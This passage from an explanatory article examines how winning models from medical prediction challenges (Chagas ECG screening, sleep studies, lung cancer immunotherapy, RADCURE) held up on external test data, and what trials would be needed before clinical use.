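| ELSA-Brasil, test set | Mostly without symptoms, different recording machines | 0.100 |

The patients in SaMi-Trop 3 resembled those in REDS-II, so the drop from 0.275 to 0.236 gives a rough idea of the effect of different machines and clinical practices. The much larger drop on ELSA-Brasil was probably due mainly to differences in the patients. Chronic Chagas disease can damage the heart and change the ECG, but most people in ELSA-Brasil had no known heart disease, so a model that had learned to recognise the damage would miss many of those who were infected.

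Reyna and colleagues attribute the small fall within REDS-II to overfitting from repeated scoring on the validation set. That may have happened, but a drop of 0.004 is too small to show it. The REDS-II test set began with 560 recordings, half of them from infected people, so chance could move one team's score by several times that amount. The overall winner's score improved from 0.445 to 0.468.

The training data may also have contributed to the poor results. One collection contained only positive recordings and another only negative ones, and the two had different sampling rates. A model could therefore lower its training error by recognising which collection a recording came from, which would not help it find infected people within a new collection.

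Reyna and colleagues consider ELSA-Brasil, where entries scored lowest, the best match for a national screening campaign. About 280 of its 13,739 people were infected. Testing 5% of the cohort would take 687 blood tests, which would find about 14 infected people if those tested were chosen at random, 28 if chosen by the median entry and 35 if chosen by the overall winner. The winner would need about 20 tests for each infection found, compared with about five in the REDS-II test data adjusted to the same infection rate. A health service that budgeted from the REDS-II score would find only about a quarter as many infections as it expected.

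After announcing the results, PhysioNet said it was planning a journal issue that would give teams another attempt at the hidden test set. Scores from a second attempt can show whether new ideas help, but they are not another outside test, because teams would already know which methods had worked on those patients and could choose their new models accordingly.

### The 2026 leader and the test hospital

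In the 2026 sleep challenge, Bao and Chatterjee's team led at the validation hospital with an age-conditioned AUROC of 0.847. For the final test, at another hospital, they chose an entry that had a lower AUROC (0.840) but a higher prevalence-based reward, the challenge's other measure (0.336 compared with 0.286).

PhysioNet scheduled the release of final scores for late September 2026. Bao and Chatterjee's conference paper reports scores from the validation hospital only, so it does not show whether their entry kept first place. They warn that the test hospital may differ in its patients, equipment, recorded signals and available metadata. Metadata is especially important for their model, which would lose any gain from the recording date if the test hospital's files lacked dates.

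Their validation score may also be somewhat too high because they used it to choose the model's inputs. Adding age, sex, body mass index and session identifiers improved the results in the training hospitals but lowered the score at the validation hospital from 0.844 to 0.828, so they left these inputs out. This was a sensible use of the leaderboard, but it tailored the model to the validation hospital, and the version with the extra inputs might have scored higher at the test hospital.

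The ranking of models can change at a different hospital. In *Rank Inversion in PSG Model Selection under Leave-One-Site-Out Evaluation*, Nagaputra, Sheng and colleagues compared three models by leaving out each training hospital in turn. A model based on one stage of sleep came first with 0.662, a mixture of four models scored 0.601, and a model using 186 summary variables scored 0.553. After the team retrained all three on the full training data, the mixture came first at the validation hospital with 0.647, and the model based on one stage of sleep came last.

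### Immunotherapy: testing on a second trial

In the DREAM lung cancer challenge, the organisers wanted models that could help doctors choose between treatments. A model might correctly identify patients who will live longer whatever treatment they receive, but that would not help with the choice. The organisers therefore scored each model on both groups of the CheckMate 026 trial, in which patients received either nivolumab or chemotherapy. For survival times, the score was

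(2 × (Cₙ − 0.5))² − (2 × (Cₖ − 0.5))²

where Cₙ is the C-index in the nivolumab group and Cₖ the C-index in the chemotherapy group. A model with a C-index of 0.65 in both groups scores 0. If it has 0.65 with nivolumab and 0.50 with chemotherapy, it scores 0.09. Squaring means that a model which ranks patients backwards can score just as well, since its predictions are useful once reversed.

The best model for predicting progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, scored 0.19. Team Netphar built it as a simple decision tree. If a tumour had fewer than 243 mutations of a certain kind, the model predicted no benefit from immunotherapy. Otherwise, it ranked patients by the amount of PD-L1, a protein on the tumour cells.

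The winning model's test on CheckMate 026 was only partly blind. Individual patients' outcomes were hidden, but Mason and colleagues report that the model's coefficients were based on summary statistics from that same trial, and say that its good performance there is therefore unsurprising. The second trial, CheckMate 227, provided a better test. Its patients received either chemotherapy or nivolumab with a second immunotherapy drug, ipilimumab, and they included people with little or no PD-L1, whom CheckMate 026 had excluded.

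| Trial and treatment | Median progression-free survival, top third of Netphar scores | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| CheckMate 026, nivolumab | 10.8 months | 3.5 months |
| CheckMate 026, chemotherapy | 5.4 months | 7.1 months |
| CheckMate 227, nivolumab and ipilimumab | 16.3 months | 2.8 months |
| CheckMate 227, chemotherapy | 5.8 months | 4.6 months |

In the second trial, high-scoring patients went a median of 10.5 months longer without progression on immunotherapy than on chemotherapy. The other patients did slightly worse on immunotherapy. This result is much stronger support for the model than its original win, because the pattern recurred in different patients on a somewhat different treatment.

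The results were less clear for other winning models. I-MIRACLE, one of the best models for overall survival, gave patients a score from 1 to 3 based on mutations and PD-L1. In CheckMate 227, median survival with immunotherapy was 44.3 months for patients with a score of 3, compared with 14.3 for a score of 2 and 16.7 for a score of 1. The score therefore distinguished a group that did well but did not separate the other two. Survival on chemotherapy also rose with the score, from 8.5 to 10.7 to 12.9 months. Mason and colleagues call these chemotherapy figures similar, but I-MIRACLE may partly identify patients who would do better on either treatment.

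The best model for predicting whose cancer would progress despite treatment, cSysImmunoOnco, had an AUROC of 0.626 in the nivolumab group of the first trial and 0.593 in the immunotherapy group of the second. Both figures are modest for a decision about cancer treatment.

Both trials compared immunotherapy to chemotherapy alone, which was then the standard treatment. Doctors now usually combine the two, and Mason and colleagues say the models need testing under that new standard. The results in the table don't show whether a patient with a low Netphar score should receive the combination. A long gap between collecting the data and finishing the challenge can mean that even an accurate model applies to a treatment choice doctors no longer make.

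### Have any winning models changed care?

The papers on these three challenges report no case of doctors using a winning model to treat a patient. Kazmierski and colleagues say that clinical use of prognostic models based on scans is limited. Mason and colleagues propose their models for a future trial and, once validated, for clinical practice. Reyna and colleagues estimate what screening with the best Chagas models would find, but do not describe a screening programme that uses them. All three contests measured how well models ranked patients whom doctors had already treated or tested.

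An accurate model can still make no difference if doctors ignore it or already know what it predicts. It can also do harm if doctors respond to a low predicted risk by stopping the treatment that kept the risk low.

A sensible first step is to run the model on new patients without showing doctors the results. This checks whether the inputs are available on the day of the decision and whether the software works with the hospital's current records. It also exposes problems that may not show up in a research data set. For example, the comparisons in the CheckMate trials grouped patients by whether they were in the top third of their group. A doctor seeing one patient has no group to rank, so the model needs a fixed cut-off before doctors can use it.

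A randomised trial can then test whether using the model helps patients. In one design, some clinics receive the predictions and others do not, and researchers compare treatment decisions, survival and side effects. Assigning whole clinics is often better than assigning individual patients, because a doctor who has learned from the model's predictions for one patient may treat the next one differently.

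To justify milder treatment, researchers need to randomise the treatment itself. Suppose the winning RADCURE model identifies a group whose two-year death rate is 5% with standard radiotherapy. That figure does not show what would happen with a lower dose. Researchers could randomly assign these patients to the standard or the lower dose and check that the lower dose did not raise the death rate by more than three percentage points. If the death rate is the same at both doses, a standard calculation shows that the trial would need about 830 patients in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out such a rise.

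At about 190 patients a year, RADCURE's hospital would take almost nine years to recruit enough patients for the trial, even if every patient were low-risk and agreed to take part, so the trial needs several hospitals. Those that took part in the outside tests are good candidates because they can already run the model and know how well it works on their own patients.
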